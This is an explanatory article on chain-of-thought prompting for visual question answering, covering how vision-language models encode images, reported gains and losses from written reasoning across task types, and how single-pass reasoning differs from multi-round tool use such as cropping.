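# Chain-of-thought prompting for visual question answering, and how multi-round tool use differs from it

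## What is visual question answering, and what does chain-of-thought prompting change?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in words about one or more images. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the open-ended form of the task with a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions that people had written about them. Today, vision-language models such as Claude, Gemini and the GPT models do this task, taking images and text as input and producing text.

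Visual questions vary widely in what they require. A model needs little more than legible letters to answer "What word is on the small sign at the back of this photograph?" To answer "How many different items are there in the picture?", it has to count every object exactly once. To find the angle x in a geometry diagram, it has to read a few labels, but most of the work is the geometry and algebra that follow.

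Visual question answering is scored on the final answer alone, so a model gets no credit for anything it writes before the answer. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten human answers to each question and scored a machine's answer as min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of people who gave the same answer, so matching three people was enough for full marks. Nearly nine in ten of the human answers were a single word. Many later benchmarks use multiple choice instead, but they also grade the final answer.

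### How an image enters the model

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as vectors (lists of numbers). An image must also be turned into a sequence of vectors before the model can use it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, could classify images well when given each image as a sequence of small square patches.

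The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical vision-language model, which consists of a vision encoder, a small merging network and a large language model. The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) describes the encoding stages of the later Qwen3.8. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a vector. The patches then exchange information through a stack of transformer layers. Finally, the merger combines each 2 × 2 block of patches into one vector, called an image token, which represents a square of 32 × 32 pixels. The square has 3,072 colour values, while the token has 2,048 numbers, along with a row and column position. The image tokens and the question's tokens go into the context, the sequence that the language model works from.

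The system may shrink an image before the model processes it. Early open models shrank images heavily. LLaVA-1.5 resized every image to 336 × 336 pixels and always produced 576 image tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). The first Qwen-VL used a fixed 448 × 448. Qwen2-VL let the number of tokens grow with the size of the image, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), and later models in the series kept that approach.

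Current commercial models set a ceiling that depends on the model and often on a setting the developer chooses. Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide for developers, gives a patch size of 28 × 28 pixels and two tiers of limits. OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels in its recent models and offers several levels of detail. Google's *Media resolution* instead assigns Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 a budget of roughly 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens per image. The same 4K photograph, 3840 × 2160 pixels, therefore reaches different models in quite different states:

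| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Image tokens or patches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1456 × 819 | 1,560 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 4,784 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | reduced to fit the budget | at most 2,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" detail (the default) | 3840 × 2160 | 8,160 |
| Gemini 4, default | not stated | about 1,120 |

Within one model, fewer image tokens mean less detail. On the older Claude tier, for example, a sign 60 pixels wide in that photograph shrinks to about 23 pixels, narrower than a single image token, and its letters may become unreadable. The counts can't be used to rank different models, because a token in one may not carry as much information as a token in another.

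### Direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting

The plainest way to use such a model is direct answering: the model gives its answer at once, with no written reasoning before it. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, write this as

a = M(I, p_d, q)

Here M is the model, I is the image or images, q is the question, a is the answer, and p_d is an instruction such as "Please generate the answer directly."

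Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting asks the model to write intermediate reasoning steps before its answer. In the same notation,

(r, a) = M(I, p_c, q)

The new instruction, p_c, is to "first think about the reasoning process as an internal monologue" and then give the final answer. The extra output r is the rationale, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. The model, the image and the question stay the same.

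The order of r and a matters because a language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. An answer can therefore make use of a rationale that comes before it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on text-only mathematics problems with two large models of the time. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning at all. The same was true when, before answering, the model wrote a row of dots equal in length to the equation needed to solve the problem. Extra output alone therefore did not explain the gain, which depended on the steps having content and coming before the answer.

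Jin and colleagues give worked examples of CoT prompting with images. In one, a diagram shows four angles, x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2, that together make a straight line. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from 2025, chose 168 degrees when it answered directly. With the CoT prompt, it wrote that the four angles add up to 180 degrees, simplified the sum to 15x/12 = 180 and reached the correct answer, 144. On a counting question, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 9 when it answered directly, but with the CoT prompt it listed seven objects and answered 7. On a question similar to the sign example, about a letter embroidered on a hat, GPT-4o-mini answered P both times, and the rationale added only a description of the hat. These three examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs, but they do show that a rationale can lead a model to a wrong answer as well as a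 right one.

### From a prompt to a trained habit

CoT prompting began as a form of few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved problems before the new one and the model continues the pattern. Standard few-shot examples pair a question with its answer. Wei and colleagues added the reasoning between the two, usually in eight examples they wrote by hand. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. On problems that need only one step, the gain was very small or negative.

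Zero-shot prompting gives an instruction and no examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that adding "Let's think step by step" was enough to make a model write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, the phrase raised the accuracy of one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, from 10.4% to 40.7%. The same model reached 48.7% with eight worked examples that included reasoning, so most of the improvement was possible without examples. The instructions that Jin and colleagues gave their vision-language models are zero-shot prompts of this kind.

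In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting improved results only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. That threshold no longer holds, largely because developers began to train models to reason instead of relying on the prompt. A reasoning model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning without being asked. In a common version of the training, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) made this approach prominent for text, and QVQ, from the Qwen team, was an early open version for images. Jin and colleagues note that reasoning models write much longer rationales than ordinary models and sometimes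 correct themselves midway.

The CoT instruction matters less for models with a built-in reasoning mode, because they reason without being asked. Experimenters often turn reasoning on or off as a setting instead. In *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, Alonso and Lapata (2026) tested seven vision-language models on documents full of tables. Six had a built-in reasoning mode, including one with only 8 billion parameters. The seventh, Qwen 3 VL-8B Instruct, did not, but it has a "Thinking" version that does.

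### What a single reasoning pass is

In a single reasoning pass, the model encodes the image once and receives no new input before it answers. This differs from a forward pass, which is one run of the model's whole network to produce one token. A single reasoning pass can be short or very long, and one that produces a 500-token rationale takes about 500 forward passes.

Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, put this in a formula. The encoder turns the image into a set of features v, and the model then draws each new token x_t from a probability distribution:

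x_t ~ P( · | x_<t, v, Q)

Q is the question and x_<t is all the text the model has written so far. That text grows at every step, while v never changes.

Su and colleagues regard the one-time encoding as a serious bottleneck. In the table above, a photograph becomes a thousand or more vectors, all of which stay in the context, so their description of the image at one point as a single static vector is too strong. The model can draw mostly on the image tokens for the left of the picture while it writes one sentence, and on those for the right while it writes the next. But it cannot go back to the original pixels to recover detail that resizing or encoding has removed. A procedure can call the model more than once and still fit the definition. Kojima and colleagues called theirs twice, once for the reasoning and once to extract the answer, but their procedure fits because the second call added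 only a fixed phrase.

In multi-round tool use, the model pauses its reasoning to call a tool, for example to enlarge one region of the image. An outside program returns an observation, which enters the context as new input. The model then continues reasoning and may make more calls before it answers.

### How to read a reported gain

Researchers usually state the effect of CoT prompting as a difference between two accuracies of the same model on the same questions:

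gain = accuracy with CoT − accuracy with direct answering

Gains are in percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 55% is a gain of 5 points, although it is a relative improvement of 10%. The gain from tools is likewise the model's accuracy with tools minus its accuracy without them.

Even this simple comparison depends on a fair baseline. Kojima and colleagues tested direct answering and CoT prompting with two ways of asking for the final answer, keeping the model and questions the same. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, direct answering scored 12.7% and CoT prompting 54.8% when the request was fitted to the answer format, an apparent gain of 42 points. With the plain words "The answer is", direct answering scored 54.3% and CoT prompting 52.3%, a loss of 2 points.

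Small samples are another reason to interpret these results cautiously. Jin and colleagues used 200 questions for most of their tasks, so each question counts for half a percentage point, and an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Testing both prompts on the same questions cancels some of that noise, but a 2-point gain for one model on one such task is still weak evidence. An average over many models is more reliable.

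Comparisons across models are much harder to interpret. If a new model with CoT prompting beats an older one that answers directly, the difference could also come from the new model being larger, having better training data or receiving more of the image. A recent Claude model, for example, receives about three times as many image tokens for the 4K photograph above as an older one does. Alonso and Lapata add that models may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training, so they compare settings within each model rather than scores between models.

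Comparisons of reasoning models fall between the two designs. Jin and colleagues compare each reasoning model with the model its developers started from, for example QVQ-72B-Preview with Qwen2-VL-72B. This is a closer comparison than one between unrelated models, but the difference in results reflects everything the extra training changed, not only the length of the rationales. Turning a reasoning mode on and off in the same model gives a cleaner test, provided that the image settings stay the same.

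## How is chain-of-thought prompting applied to images?

When chain-of-thought prompting appeared in 2022, the language models that gained most from it could not take images as input. Researchers first converted images into text, then trained small models that could use image features. From late 2023, they could prompt large models that accept images directly.

### Reasoning from a caption

In *Learn to Explain*, Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built ScienceQA, a set of 21,208 multiple-choice questions from elementary and high school science lessons. Nearly half include an image. Most questions also come with a lecture, which gives general knowledge about the topic, and an explanation, which gives the specific reason the answer is correct. The lecture and explanation together serve as a rationale, which made the dataset well suited to trying chain-of-thought methods on images.

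Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3, which reads only text, so a separate model wrote a short caption for each image. The prompt contained this caption, the question, any accompanying text and the answer options, along with two solved examples. GPT-3 scored 73.97% when the examples gave only the answer and 75.17% when they also gave the lecture and explanation. On questions with images, its score barely rose, from 67.28% to 67.43%, while people scored 87.50%.

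Even the 1.20-point gain is weak evidence that reasoning before answering helps, because the examples gave the answer first, then the word "BECAUSE", then the lecture and explanation. GPT-3 followed the same order, so its explanation came too late to affect its choice. Lu and colleagues also tried the usual chain-of-thought order, with the reasoning first, on 1,000 test questions. Accuracy fell from 73.6% to between 51.5% and 60.6%, depending on what GPT-3 had to write before answering. They attributed the drop mainly to the length of the text, because GPT-3 often stopped early or hit its output limit before giving an answer.

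They also estimated how much a perfect rationale could help by adding the annotated lecture and explanation to the question. GPT-3 then scored 94.13%, which is 18.96 points above its best result without them. The lecture alone gave no gain (73.59%), so nearly all the improvement came from the explanation. However, many explanations describe what the picture shows and end by stating the answer. The result therefore shows that GPT-3 could follow a correct rationale, but not that it could have made a similar gain by reasoning on its own from a one-line caption.

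### Training a small model to write the rationale first

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used the same dataset, ScienceQA, with a far smaller model, a version of Google's T5 with about 200 million parameters. They trained the model on its annotated rationales, so it writes rationales without a chain-of-thought prompt, although the work often appears in lists of prompting methods.

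In the first experiments, which used only text, a model trained to answer directly scored 81.63%, while one trained to write the rationale and then the answer scored 69.32%. The 512-token output limit could not explain the drop, since no output reached 400 tokens.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues trained two models separately, one to write a rationale and one to answer the question using that rationale. Accuracy rose to 78.57%, which recovered most of the loss from having one small model produce both in a single output, but was still 3 points below direct answering. They then read 50 of the two-stage version's wrong answers and found that the rationale contained an invented fact about the image in 56% of them.

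One example is a question about whether two magnets will attract or repel each other. The text says that the magnets "are placed as shown" and adds a hint that magnets that attract pull together and magnets that repel push apart. In the picture, the north pole of one magnet faces the south pole of the other, so they attract. The text-only model never received the picture, but the training rationales for such questions always include a sentence about which poles are closest, so it wrote that the south pole of one magnet was closest to the south pole of the other. It then reasoned correctly from this false premise that like poles repel, and wrongly answered "repel".

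The rationales also scored 90.73 out of 100 on a standard measure of word overlap with the annotated text, which made them look better than they were. Writing "south" instead of the correct "north" barely changes that score but reverses the answer.

Adding a caption to the input of both stages raised accuracy by only 0.80 points, to 79.37%. Zhang and colleagues then gave both models the image itself. Each text token gathers information from the image's patch vectors through attention, and a learned gate then mixes this with the text:

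H = (1 − λ) · H_text + λ · H_image

H_text is the representation of the text, H_image is the image information that the text tokens take from the patches, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each goes into the result. Adding these image features raised two-stage accuracy from 78.57% to 85.31% and corrected 60.7% of the errors that had come from invented visual facts, including the error on the magnet question.

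The image features account for the rise of almost 7 points. In the small model, they added only about 1 point to direct answering, so they helped mainly by making the rationales true. The rationale added 2.69 points over direct answering with the same features, which scored 82.62%. With a larger model of 738 million parameters, the two-stage method scored 90.45%, almost 6 points more than the 84.56% scored without the split into stages.

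Zhang and colleagues examined 50 errors that remained in the full system and classed 80% as commonsense mistakes, a group that included misread maps and miscounted objects. Better reasoning might not have fixed many of these.

### Prompt formats that describe before they decide

Most large language models still could not process images in 2023, and in *DDCoT*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2023) used prompting alone to try to stop them from inventing visual facts. When they gave a model a question about a diagram with the vague caption "a food web", it made up the animals and plants in the diagram. Human raters scored the truthfulness of rationales at 0.883 out of 1 when the model had no visual information and 0.602 when it had a caption.

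DDCoT divides the work between a language model and a vision model:

1. The language model breaks the question into sub-questions. The prompt tells it to assume that it knows nothing about the picture and to answer "Uncertain" wherever it would need to look.
2. A vision model, BLIP-2, answers the sub-questions that the language model marked as uncertain.
3. The language model reads all the answers, with a warning that some may be wrong, and writes a rationale from those it considers valid.

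A final prompt combines the rationale with the original question. On ScienceQA, GPT-3 scored 78.09% and ChatGPT 80.15% with this method, compared with 75.17% and 78.31% with earlier chain-of-thought prompts that included solved examples. On questions with images, ChatGPT gained 4.61 points. The raters' truthfulness score rose back to 0.855.

DDCoT's gain comes partly from added visual information, not just better reasoning. After the reasoning has started, BLIP-2 answers specific questions with visual information that the caption left out. DDCoT is therefore not strictly a single reasoning pass, and it resembles a tool loop that always runs for exactly one round.

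GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available GPT-4 model with vision, made a separate vision model unnecessary. In *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added two sentences to each question they gave it: "First, describe the image information relevant to the question. Then, provide your answer."

One test of chain-of-thought prompting on images had GPT-4V describe the images before answering. It used Winoground, a benchmark of 400 items, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The model has to match the captions to the images. For example, one caption reads "the coffee is poured before it is ground". One image shows whole beans falling into a grinder, and the other shows someone pouring ground coffee. Asked directly, GPT-4V incorrectly picked the image of someone pouring ground coffee.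 When it described both images first, it noted that the coffee in that image was already ground, and it correctly picked the image of the beans.

An item counts towards the group score, the strictest score, only if the model picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. GPT-4V's group score rose from 39.25% to 58.75%. Most of the improvement came from choosing between two images, where accuracy rose from 46.25% to 68.75%. Accuracy in choosing between two captions rose less, from 69.25% to 75.25%.

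Wu and colleagues point out that the description adds no new information, since the model writes it from an image it already has. They think the format helps because it turns an unfamiliar task into two that models have been trained on extensively, captioning images and reasoning over text. One of their experiments supports this. They gave GPT-4V's description, without the image, to GPT-4 and asked it to write some analysis before choosing between the captions. It scored 78.75%, compared with 75.25% when GPT-4V described the image and answered in one response. The descriptions contained most of the information the task needed, but GPT-4V sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from a correct one. Its accuracy reached 80.00% when it made the decision in a separate turn with the image still available.

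A plain description can leave out how objects relate to each other. Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models*, instead asked for a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in an image, their attributes and their relationships. The first prompt contains the image and the question, and asks for a scene graph in the JSON data format, limited to what matters for the question. The second prompt adds the scene graph to the image and question, and asks for the answer.

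On Winoground, the scene graph raised GPT-4V's group score from 33.5% to 43.3%, about 2 points more than the 41.0% it reached with the generic instruction "Let's think step by step". On general benchmarks, that instruction often lowered scores. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, scored 68.2% on SEED-Bench when it answered directly, 66.7% with the instruction and 69.7% with a scene graph. On a subset of SEED-Bench, using a caption instead of the graph gave about a third of the graph's gain.

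The two Winoground studies don't show which format is better. Both tested direct answering with GPT-4V, but one reported a group score of 39.25% and the other 33.5%. This gap of almost 6 points means that prompt wording, model version or scoring differed enough between the studies to hide the differences between formats.

### From prompted formats to trained ones

Even when a prompt asks for a description of the image, the model may jump to a conclusion and then try to justify it. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2024) often saw this in open models, so in *LLaVA-CoT* they trained one to respond in four fixed stages. The model summarizes how it will approach the problem, captions the relevant parts of the image, reasons through the problem, and then states a conclusion. Special tags mark the beginning and end of each stage, and the user sees only the conclusion.

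To get training data, Xu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to answer about 99,000 existing visual questions in these four stages. They then trained Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on the results, which raised its average score on six benchmarks from 56.6% to 62.4%. They also trained comparison versions. Training on the original questions and short answers, with no reasoning, gave 59.0%. Adding the staged reasoning without the tags gave 60.9%, and adding the tags gave 62.4%. The reasoning and the tags together therefore account for 3.4 of the 5.8 points gained, and more than a third of the improvement would have come from ordinary extra training.

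The model can also search for better answers stage by stage. At each stage after the summary, it can write several candidates, and a separate scoring model keeps the best. If none scores well enough, the procedure goes back and rewrites the previous stage, in case the real problem is a poor caption. This raised the average to 65.5% but required much more computation. The trained stages improved fine-grained perception by only 0.4 points on one benchmark, compared with almost 19 points for mathematics.

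Scene graphs are now used to create training data as well as prompts. In *SceneAlign* (2026), a model writes a good rationale from the image, its scene graph and the correct answer, and a bad one from a scene graph without the image. Open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters are then trained to favour the good rationales.

The prompted formats lost much of their advantage as models improved. *AIM-CoT* (Li and Ma, 2025) compared several of them on four open models, taking some figures from earlier papers. On ScienceQA with no solved examples, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 73.5% without any chain-of-thought method, 73.4% with the scene-graph format, 72.9% with DDCoT, and 69.8% with a version of the two-stage method from Multimodal-CoT. With the smaller Qwen2-VL-7B, the scene graph raised the score by 0.1 points and the other two formats lowered it. On Chameleon-7B, the weakest of the four models,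 all three formats raised the score by 1 to 3 points. Li and Ma were promoting a rival method, and all four models are weaker than those available in late 2026, but the results fit the idea that a format mainly helps models that don't already organise their answers well.

### Chains that contain pieces of the image

In every format so far, the rationale consists of text. Another group of methods puts parts of the image into the chain as well.

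*Visual CoT* (2024) trained a model to locate the relevant part of an image before answering a question about it. The model first writes the coordinates of a bounding box, a rectangle around that part. The system crops the image to this box, pads the crop to a square and scales it to 336 × 336 pixels, the input size of the vision encoder. The encoder converts the crop into image tokens, which are added to those of the whole image in the context, and the model then answers. Because the crop is encoded at the full input size, a small word on a large page covers many more image tokens than it does when the whole page is encoded.

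A single box suits a question about one label on one sign. It works less well when the answer depends on several places, such as which country in a chart grew fastest, because the box either misses some of them or covers so much that the crop hardly helps. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Watch Wider and Think Deeper*, using questions they chose for their complexity. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 70.5% when it answered directly, 72.0% when it drew one box first, and 74.5% with a chain of several linked regions, each with a short description. A text-recognition program helped place these regions, so some of the extra gain may come from that program.

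*Interleaved-Modal Chain-of-Thought* (2024) needs neither bounding boxes nor training. While the model writes its rationale, the system tracks the attention from the text to each image patch. Whenever the model starts a new line, the system inserts the tokens of the patches with the most attention into the rationale. One variant saves time by copying what the model has already computed for those tokens. The reported gains over earlier chain-of-thought methods are up to 14%. This appears to be a relative gain on a free-text benchmark, where the overlap score rose from 22.1 to 25.2. In the multiple-choice results that Li and Ma list, Qwen2-VL-7B improved by only about half a point over no chain of thought.

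Li and Ma suspected the choice of patches. They checked 1,000 questions and found that in more than three quarters of them, the overlap between the most-attended regions and the regions that really mattered was below 50%. The moment of insertion seemed just as arbitrary, since a new line doesn't mean that the model needs to look at anything. Their method, AIM-CoT, changes both. It inserts image regions when the model's attention jumps from the text to the image by more than a set threshold. And it chooses the region that most reduces the model's uncertainty about its next word:

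IG(R) = H(Y | I, x, y_<t) − H(Y | I, x, y_<t, R)

IG is the information gain from region R, and H is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words Y and low when it concentrates it on one. I is the image, x is the question and y_<t is the text so far. The method tries a pool of candidate regions, keeps the one with the largest gain, and repeats with that region included until it has enough regions.

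With Qwen2.5-VL-32B on ScienceQA, AIM-CoT scored 76.8%, against 75.1% for the attention-based method and 73.5% for no chain of thought. It took up to 1.36 times as long to run as the attention-based method. A weakness of its criterion is that lower entropy only means more confidence, so a region that makes the model more confident in a wrong word would also count as informative.

Two properties place these methods between chain-of-thought prompting and multi-round tool use. The first is whether visual detail lost in the first encoding can still enter the context, as it can in tool use with cropping. The second is whether the model itself initiates another look at the image.

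*Visual CoT* has the first property but only part of the second, because the model chooses where to look but must do so exactly once. The interleaved methods repeat image patches that the model has already encoded. This puts the right evidence next to the sentence it supports, but it can't make a blurred word readable, and the model never requests anything. DDCoT gets new visual facts from BLIP-2, but its schedule allows only one round.

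Later datasets have moved closer to tool use. *VisReason* (2025) extends the *Visual CoT* data, most of which had boxes but no written reasoning, by adding rationales and narrowing the region step by step. It crops again whenever the current box is still much larger than the correct one. The prompt that *VLM-R³* (2025) uses to generate its training data already calls for multi-round tool use. It requires the model to call a "Crop" tool at least once, give the coordinates in a structured format, and continue thinking after each operation until it reaches an answer.

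### Does the form of the intermediate step matter?

*Visual Thoughts* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of intermediate step within the same models. The model either wrote a description of the image, wrote a scene graph, received an edited version of the image, or received a newly generated one. Outside tools made the edited images, for example by marking objects or estimating depth, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 made the new ones. The model received each picture once, with no further rounds.

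The table gives average accuracy over nine groups of questions from four benchmarks, in percent, and the average length of a response.

| Step before the answer | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added step | 34.4 | 56.1 | 48.6 | 56.8 | not stated |
| Description | 38.6 | 59.8 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 139 text |
| Scene graph | 39.5 | 60.4 | 55.6 | 61.4 | 364 text |
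| Edited image | 40.1 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 63.8 | 92 text, 1,113 image |
| Generated image | 42.3 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 62.4 | 89 text, 393 image |

All four kinds of step raised every model's average. For GPT-4o, the best kind beat the worst by 2.4 points, about half the gain from the worst kind. Descriptions did well on questions about an overall scene, and edited images did better where GPT-4o had to pick out fine detail. On a benchmark about the attributes of small objects, generated images cut Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 68.7% to 51.3%, presumably because a generated picture doesn't contain the small details of the real one.

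Cheng and colleagues then scored the intermediate steps by hand from 0 to 3. Accuracy correlated strongly (above 0.8) with how clearly a step expressed the visual facts needed to answer the question, but barely (below 0.15) with how faithfully it reproduced the original image. Concise steps also did better. The researchers judged the steps themselves, and may have rated some as clearer because they led to right answers. Still, the pattern agrees with the Winoground result, where GPT-4 chose captions well from a short description that left out most of the picture.

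## On which visual questions does step-by-step reasoning help?

The format of a rationale usually changes accuracy by a few points, but the kind of question can determine whether step-by-step reasoning helps or hurts. Jin and colleagues measured this with 14 non-reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, each of which answered the same questions directly and with a CoT prompt. Six of the 12 tasks mainly test perception, such as counting objects, and the other six mainly test reasoning, such as solving a geometry problem.

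The table gives the average gain from the CoT prompt in percentage points. The last column compares one reasoning model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, with its base model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Task | What the model has to do | Gain from CoT prompt | Gain of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking over its base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve a problem from a diagram | +6.1 | +18.0 |
| Several images | Compare or combine pictures | +4.9 | +3.7 |
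| Science | Answer advanced questions about charts, tables and figures | +2.9 | +10.5 |
| Logic | Find the missing part of a visual pattern | +1.9 | +8.8 |
| Hallucination | Decide whether a statement about the picture is true | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| Reading text | Read words in photographs, charts and web pages | +0.8 | −2.0 |
| Spatial relations | Work out where things lie relative to each other | +0.6 | −8.3 |
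| General test | Answer a mixture of visual questions | +0.5 | +2.4 |
| Algorithms | Carry out a procedure on a pictured puzzle | +0.2 | +24.7 |
| Everyday knowledge | Combine the picture with common knowledge | −3.3 | +10.5 |
| Locating objects | Give the bounding box of a described object | −4.6 | −1.3 |
| Counting | Count the objects in a scene | −4.8 | +8.5 |

Nearly all the models improved on mathematics, science and questions about several images with the CoT prompt. In mathematics and science, a model typically has to take a few facts from the picture and then reason in text. With several images, the models tended to describe each one and then reason over the descriptions, much as GPT-4V did on Winoground.

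One puzzle in the algorithms task shows how writing can help. A 3 × 3 grid contains fresh and rotten kiwis, and every minute the rot spreads to the fresh kiwis directly beside a rotten one. The question is how many minutes pass before no fresh kiwi is left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 6 when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it listed the contents of each cell in words, so it no longer needed the picture. It then updated the list minute by minute and correctly answered 2.

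Counting objects or drawing a box around a shirt requires much less reasoning once the model has looked at the image. Jin and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning is unnecessary for such questions and may even distract the model.

The average gains for logic and algorithms were near zero, but larger models tended to gain on these two tasks, while smaller ones often gained nothing or lost accuracy. CoT could still lead a large model to a wrong answer. GPT-4o solved a number puzzle correctly when it answered directly. With the CoT prompt, it tried adding opposite numbers, then rows of three, then averages. It arrived at 6, which was not one of the options, and then gave the wrong answer, 8.

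Most of the tasks come from a single benchmark, so "counting" here means counting objects in computer-generated scenes. Jin and colleagues also took only one answer per question, and the model chose its words with some randomness, so a difference of a point or two between tasks means little.

### The same division in text

Two years earlier, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found a similar division for questions without images in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared CoT prompting with direct answering, in 1,218 comparisons. CoT prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracing a path through a graph, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Average accuracy on all other tasks was 56.8% with CoT prompting and 56.1% without it.

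Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests with 14 language models and 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. The equals sign is a crude marker of questions that involve calculation.

To find out why, they separated planning, which turns a problem into equations or formal statements, from execution, which works through these to an answer. CoT prompting helped mainly with execution. Models did better still when they wrote only the plan and an outside solver program carried it out, so the problems that gained most from written reasoning were also the ones that suited a tool.

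These results are from 2024 and concern prompting, so they don't show what reasoning models can do. But they suggest why step-by-step reasoning also helps most with mathematics when questions involve images. A model can keep intermediate results in a written rationale, which matters most when an answer takes several dependent steps.

### Models trained to reason

Most of the open reasoning models that Jin and colleagues tested gained no more over their base models than a chain-of-thought prompt achieves. Averaged over all 12 tasks, the two models with 7 billion parameters scored 0.6 and 1.6 points higher than their base models, the one with 32 billion scored 0.1 lower, and the two with 72 billion scored 1.8 and 2.3 lower. Jin and colleagues think the training had concentrated on mathematics problems and neglected other skills.

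Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained 6.3 points on average. It gained 24.7 points on the algorithm puzzles, where the CoT prompt had barely helped. It also gained 8.5 points on counting and 10.5 on everyday knowledge, two of the three tasks on which the prompt had lowered accuracy. Written reasoning therefore doesn't always hurt counting, and a model's training can affect whether it does. But the model lost 8.3 points on spatial relations.

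This comparison covers only one pair of models, so the small samples matter more than they would in an average over many models. The gains on algorithms and mathematics are clear, but the changes of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

### Which steps go wrong

Jin and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of four models by hand to see where reasoning fails. In a perception error, the model misses or misreads something in the image. In a visual reasoning error, it sees the content correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it. In a textual reasoning error, it interprets the picture correctly but then makes a slip, such as a mistake in arithmetic. Visual reasoning errors made up more than 80% of the errors on the logic puzzles and a large share of those in mathematics.

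Jin and colleagues then broke the mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions, which they call probes. For example, one problem is to find a length y in a diagram of triangles. One of its visual probes is how the two triangles with side y are related (they are similar). A textual probe is to solve (12 − 8)/y = y/8 for y, which doesn't require the picture. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the probes and GPT-4.1 filtered them. In a manual check of 400 probes, 93.0% of the mathematics probes and 88.5% of the logic probes were correct.

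Models did better on the textual probes than on the visual ones, by an average of 20%. Across models, scores on the full problems correlated more strongly with scores on the visual probes (0.84 in mathematics and 0.88 in logic) than with scores on the textual ones (0.70 and 0.79). These differences are modest, and all four correlations are high, probably because strong models do better at everything. The correlations fit the idea that visual steps limit performance, but they can't show that better visual steps would fix the answers.

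To measure how often models return to the picture while they reason, Jin and colleagues also cut each rationale into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 label each part for verbal and visual reflection. In verbal reflection, the model questioned its own argument, for example by writing that an earlier assumption might be wrong. In visual reflection, it reconsidered what it saw, for example by writing that it should check the image again. In reasoning models, verbal reflection peaked in the middle of the rationale, while visual reflection declined steadily from the start. The paper's title, *Look Light, Think Heavy*, refers to this pattern.

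The labelling instructions weaken this result somewhat because they count "actively describing" visual elements, as well as reassessing them, as visual reflection. A model naturally describes a picture before it starts calculating, so some decline would appear even if it checked the image sensibly throughout.

Jin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by covering essential parts of the images with mosaics, so that the right response was to decline to answer. The reasoning models then wrote more reflections of both kinds but still rarely declined, so the reflections seem to have had little effect on what the models did next. The researchers also found that, as the rationale grew longer, the models attended more to their own text and less to the image tokens. Neither finding establishes that this shift causes wrong answers.

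### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, seven tasks with simple shapes, such as deciding whether two circles overlap or counting how often two lines cross. Expected human accuracy is 100%, but four leading models of the time averaged 58.07%.

The same study also compared two reasoning models with their ordinary versions. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 71.59%, about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 72.75%, while QVQ scored 11.65 points lower than Qwen2-VL. On the line-crossing task, both reasoning models scored clearly lower than their ordinary versions, with 77.5% against 85.4% for the Gemini pair and 37.1% against 65.0% for the Qwen pair. The same Gemini pair showed large gains from reasoning in mathematics and algorithms, so the type of question must explain much of the difference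 between those results and these.

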